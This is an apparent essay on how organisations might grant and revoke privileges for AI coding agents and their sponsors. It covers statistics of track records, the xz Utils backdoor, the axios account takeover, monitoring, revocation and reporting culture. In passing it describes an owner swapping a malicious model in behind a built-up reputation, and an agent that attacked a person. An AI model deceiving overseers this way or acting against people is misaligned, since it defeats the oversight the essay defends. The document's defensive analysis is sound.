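A programmer who merges ten AI-written changes a week would need almost six years without an accident to show that fewer than one change in a thousand does serious damage. Even that rate would be far too high if the damage were wiping a hospital's records.

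These figures are upper limits, not forecasts. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, calculate that after ten clean runs, someone who began with no idea of the failure rate should estimate about an 8% chance that the next run fails. They object to promoting an agent after ten approvals because ten is too few to distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time.

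An organisation can learn even less from a record about whether the sponsor would catch a dangerous action, because most tasks don't include one. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, 3,000 actions contain about three. A sponsor who caught all three could still miss up to 63% of dangerous actions. If the organisation planted 30 faults and the sponsor caught them all, that upper limit would fall to about 10%, at least for similar faults.

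The calculation also assumes that the tasks are independent and that someone would have noticed a failure. Editing the same kind of file 3,000 times is much weaker evidence of an agent's reliability than doing 3,000 different jobs. When a study reports no side effects from a drug, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. The same question applies to a project that learns of faults only from user complaints.

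Reviewers can make a record look better than the work behind it. Suppose a contributor has 300 accepted changes that never caused trouble, but reviewers sent 15 of them back for repairs first. The contributor's failure rate was zero, but it would have been 5% without review, and contributors with good records usually get less review. A project can partly correct for this by counting the repairs as failures, but it can't count faults that the contributor avoided only because someone was checking. Taneja and Weber, whose company sells a system that gives agents more freedom as their records grow, concede that they know of no way to correct for this fully from the record alone.

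Even an accurate record can support very different conclusions. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyses safety tests in which an AI agent attempts each step of a dangerous task and always fails. In one example, the task has four steps and the agent has failed ten times at each. If a failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record shows, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same record supports that conclusion for only ten attempts. The tests don't show which situation the agent will be in.

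### When the work or the tool has changed

People often earn their records on easier work than the privilege would let them do. Suppose a sponsor has 300 clean AI-assisted changes, 290 of them corrections to the manual and ten of them changes to the login system. The 300 changes together suggest a failure rate below 1%, but judging from the ten login changes alone, the failure rate for login work could still be as high as 26%. Taneja and Weber's system keeps a separate record for each type of action on each resource, so an agent can't use its work on the manual to gain access to the login code.

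A record from before the sponsor used AI has a different weakness, because it mostly shows how well she writes code, and her new job is to find mistakes in code she didn't write. Dissanayake and colleagues found that even advanced programmers left 43% of hidden faults unfixed. If 5% of an AI tool's changes contained such a fault, a programmer who missed faults at that rate would let through six or seven in 300 changes, even if her previous 300 handwritten changes had been flawless. Her old record is still useful evidence that she knows the project and answers for her mistakes.

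The AI model may also have changed since the sponsor earned the record. Sponsors learn where a particular model tends to go wrong, but its replacement may make different mistakes. The change can come from an ordinary update that the sponsor didn't choose. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) warns that an owner could also build up an agent's reputation and then secretly swap in a malicious model.

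### The contributor who earned trust in order to abuse it

The xz Utils attack of 2024 is the best-known case of someone building a good record for a bad purpose. xz is a free file-compression tool that many Linux systems rely on. Its maintainer, Lasse Collin, was an unpaid volunteer.

According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), a contributor using the name Jia Tan sent a harmless first change in October 2021, followed by more that still look fine in hindsight. In the spring of 2022, two other people began complaining that the maintainer, Collin, was too slow and should hand the project over. Their email addresses don't seem to have appeared anywhere else online, so the attacker probably invented both people. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems, that xz was a hobby, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role.

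By the end of 2022 Jia Tan was changing the code directly, which a co-maintainer could do without anyone's approval (The Intercept, 2024). As co-maintainer, Jia Tan also published a release for the first time in March 2023, and that month arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source programs. In January 2024 they gained control of the project's web page.

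The next month, Jia Tan hid malicious code in files that xz used for testing. Such files often look like gibberish, so reviewers had little reason to study them. Another piece of the attack was only in the packages that Jia Tan prepared for release, so people reading the project's public code wouldn't see it. On several widely used versions of Linux, the backdoor would have let the attacker run commands on a computer without logging in.

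An engineer who had no role in the project found the backdoor by accident. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, describes noticing that remote logins were using too much processing power and taking 0.8 seconds instead of the usual 0.3. He traced the delay to xz and published a warning on 29 March, about five weeks after the first infected release. By then, few Linux systems other than test versions had adopted an infected release.

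Jia Tan's record was accurate, since they had done more than two years of useful work. A project that required three years would only have made the attack take more effort. That effort still deters people who want quick results, but AI may reduce it, since one attacker with good agents could supply useful changes to dozens of projects under different names. Vouch's shared lists would make each success more valuable to the attacker.

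Dividing the powers that Jia Tan accumulated would have been a more reliable defence. If a second person had built each release from the public code and compared the result with Jia Tan's package, they would have noticed the extra piece, regardless of Jia Tan's reputation. But xz had nobody available to do this. Collin gave away so much power because he needed help, and many small projects are in the same position.

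### When someone steals a trusted account

An honest sponsor's track record is no protection if someone else is using their account. On 31 March 2026 an attacker took over the account of Jason Saayman, the lead maintainer of axios, a library that many JavaScript programs use to communicate over the web.

In *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, Solar Designer (2026) quotes Saayman's description of the attack. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace with fake staff profiles. They then arranged a video meeting, where he saw a message that something on his computer was out of date. He installed the supposed update, which gave the attackers control of the machine. Techzine's *Axios supply chain attack victim posts postmortem to prevent a repeat* attributes the campaign to a North Korean group.

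The attackers used his account to publish two infected versions of axios. When users posted warnings, the attackers used the same account to delete them. Another collaborator alerted users and contacted npm, the service that distributes the library. npm removed the infected versions just under three hours after the first appeared. The collaborator couldn't revoke the stolen account's access himself because that account had higher permissions than his. *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT* (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026) covers the incident.

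Tiers made this attack worse, because the most trusted account outranked everyone who noticed the problem and could silence them. A project could instead let any maintainer suspend any other for a day, and require two people to lift the suspension early. A malicious maintainer could misuse that power, but an unnecessary one-day suspension usually does much less harm than three hours of infected releases.

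Hardware keys make it harder to log in as someone else, but they may not stop an attacker who already controls the owner's computer. If the owner had an AI agent with standing permission to merge code, the attacker would control the agent too. Attackers can do widespread damage with a stolen account even without an agent. VentureBeat (2026) reports that a self-copying program called Shai-Hulud spread from one maintainer's account to more than 500 packages in September 2025.

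### Whose record it should be

An organisation could keep a track record for the sponsor, for the AI system, or for the two working together. The joint record is the most relevant for deciding how much of the work can go unreviewed, because how many faults reach users depends on how often the AI makes them and how often the sponsor misses them.

Suppose an AI system puts a hidden fault in 4% of its changes and its sponsor misses half of these faults, so 2% of changes reach users with a fault. A new model puts hidden faults in only 1% of its changes, but they are subtler and the sponsor misses 90% of them, so 0.9% of changes reach users with a fault. Someone who combined the sponsor's old record with the new model's test results would have predicted 0.5%.

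The objection to joint records is that they take too long to build. With 20 sponsors and three AI models, there are 60 combinations, and a project would need 18,000 clean tasks to show that each one fails less than 1% of the time. Few projects could complete that many tasks and then start again with every new model.

A workable compromise would use the separate records of the sponsor and the model to decide how much review a new pairing needs at first. A careful sponsor who switches to a well-tested model might have a colleague review her first 30 changes with it, while an unknown sponsor might need review for the first 300. Some evidence should still count only towards the sponsor's record or only towards the model's. Hiding a mistake or lying about having tested something should count against a sponsor whatever tool they use next. If twenty sponsors report the same fault in one model, every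 sponsor using that model needs closer review.

### Keeping privileges in line with current evidence

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would automatically revoke an agent's permissions. These depend on continuous validation, in which monitoring keeps updating the agent's reputation. The proposal is for a future market of agents, though existing organisations use simpler versions of some of its parts.

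Clinicians' hospital privileges already expire after a fixed period. For AI tools, a change in conditions matters more than reaching a set end date, so a project might also end a sponsor's extra privileges when the model changes or after six months without activity.

*Sampling*, which means checking some of a trusted sponsor's work at random, is slow to detect gradual decline. Suppose a sponsor merges 50 AI-assisted changes a month, and the share with a serious fault rises to 10%. If a colleague rereads five changes a month and finds half the faults in them, the first discovery will take four months on average, by which time the sponsor will have merged about 20 faulty changes. Rereading 20 a month would cut this to one month and about five faulty changes. Sampling heavily just after a new model arrives and lightly afterwards would probably take less work than sampling heavily all the time.

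Demotion after an incident is harder to get right, because good sponsors have accidents too. Over 300 tasks, a sponsor whose work fails 0.5% of the time has a 78% chance of at least one failure, and a sponsor who fails 2% of the time is almost certain to have one. Demoting people after a single failure would punish most of the better sponsors along with the worse ones. Demoting them after four would catch about 85% of the worse group and only 7% of the better one, but a failure as serious as wiping a database should lead to demotion the first time.

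In Taneja and Weber's system, any rejection resets an agent's count of approvals to zero. To show that its failure rate is below 5%, an agent would need 59 clean approvals in a row, and an agent whose failure rate is exactly 5% would need 392 approvals on average to get there. Taneja and Weber accept that this is too much work for actions the agent rarely takes. They also always require approval for 13 of their 33 types of action, such as deploying software or deleting a repository. That seems right, since no realistic record could show that an irreversible mistake is rare enough.

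Organisations can avoid some of these errors by requiring less evidence to pause an agent than to demote its sponsor. A pause does little harm, so an automatic system can impose one on slight evidence. Organisations should demote the sponsor only after someone has found out what happened, partly because people can fake evidence. Tomašev and colleagues list threats to their market that include a customer who falsely reports failures in order to damage a competing agent's reputation.

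Limits on delegating privileges matter when one agent gives part of its job to another. A coding agent might ask a second agent to file a bug report, which doesn't require permission to change the code. Tomašev and colleagues would have each agent hand over only the permissions the smaller task requires. At certain points in a long chain of delegation, they would also require an agent either to accept full liability for everything further down or to stop and ask the human for new authority.

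Current technology supports this poorly. Many applications act for their users through OAuth, a standard under which the user approves a fixed set of permissions. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue that OAuth suits stable services but not agents that recruit other agents as they work. They propose permissions that narrow at each step and can carry conditions, such as expiring after ten seconds or working only inside a company's network. They proved some properties of the design mathematically and measured its speed on large artificial examples.

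Credentials that bind an agent to its owner would let a website or project check who is responsible for an unfamiliar agent. Ramil and colleagues propose one with four parts: a fingerprint of the model, a profile of how the agent normally behaves, a cryptographic key, and a time-limited authorisation from a human. Comparing the agent's behaviour with the profile is meant to reveal whether the model has been swapped. Such a credential would have helped Scott Shambaugh identify the owner of the agent that attacked him, if the sites the agent used had required one. But a thief who controlled the owner's computer might be able to authorise agents in the owner's name.

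| Measure | Already in use | Only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Expiry** | Hospitals review clinicians' privileges every two years | Agents' permissions that last only while monitoring supports them |
| **Sampling** | Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires it in the final phase, which the pilot hadn't reached by August | Random checks on trusted maintainers' AI-assisted work |
| **Revocation** | AI companies can withdraw a customer's access; Microsoft's sponsors can disable an agent | Automatic revocation for every agent in a chain |
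| **Limits on passing privileges on** | OAuth permissions, fixed once the user approves them | Permissions that narrow at each step |
| **Binding an agent to its owner** | Microsoft's named sponsors, within one company | Credentials that work between organisations |

Experts also regard much of this as unfinished. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what AI security most needed, and permission frameworks for agents ranked third in importance. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its recommendations.

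### Keeping people willing to report mistakes

If sponsors lose privileges whenever they report a mistake, they have a reason not to report mistakes. The organisation's records would then show fewer mistakes even as its software became more dangerous.

Aviation has the best-known evidence that protecting people increases reporting. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for reporting their own errors. A law passed in 2001 made reports confidential and protected those who filed them promptly, except in cases such as gross negligence. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg's *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) describes how reports rose from 15 in the year before the system began to 980 in its first year. A rise in actual errors is unlikely to explain such a large increase, but protection may not explain all of it either, because the law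 also made reporting compulsory.

Reported errors can also be a misleading measure of performance. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital nursing units and found that those with better-rated leadership had more recorded medication errors. She concluded that nurses in those units were more willing to report them. Eight units are too few to be conclusive, but the finding suggests that a project that judges sponsors by their reported errors could easily demote the most honest ones.

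In the United States, pilots who unintentionally break a rule and report it to NASA within ten days can generally avoid a fine or a suspended licence, although the aviation regulator may still record the violation. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. An open-source project could similarly let sponsors keep their tier if they reported an AI tool's mistake within a few days. The project would pause the tool's permission for that kind of task until someone found the cause, and a sponsor who concealed a mistake would lose the tier.

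This protection would work best for mistakes that the organisation probably wouldn't discover by itself. It should not cover deliberate abuse. A sponsor who reports the same avoidable mistake every month may be honest but still needs a reviewer.
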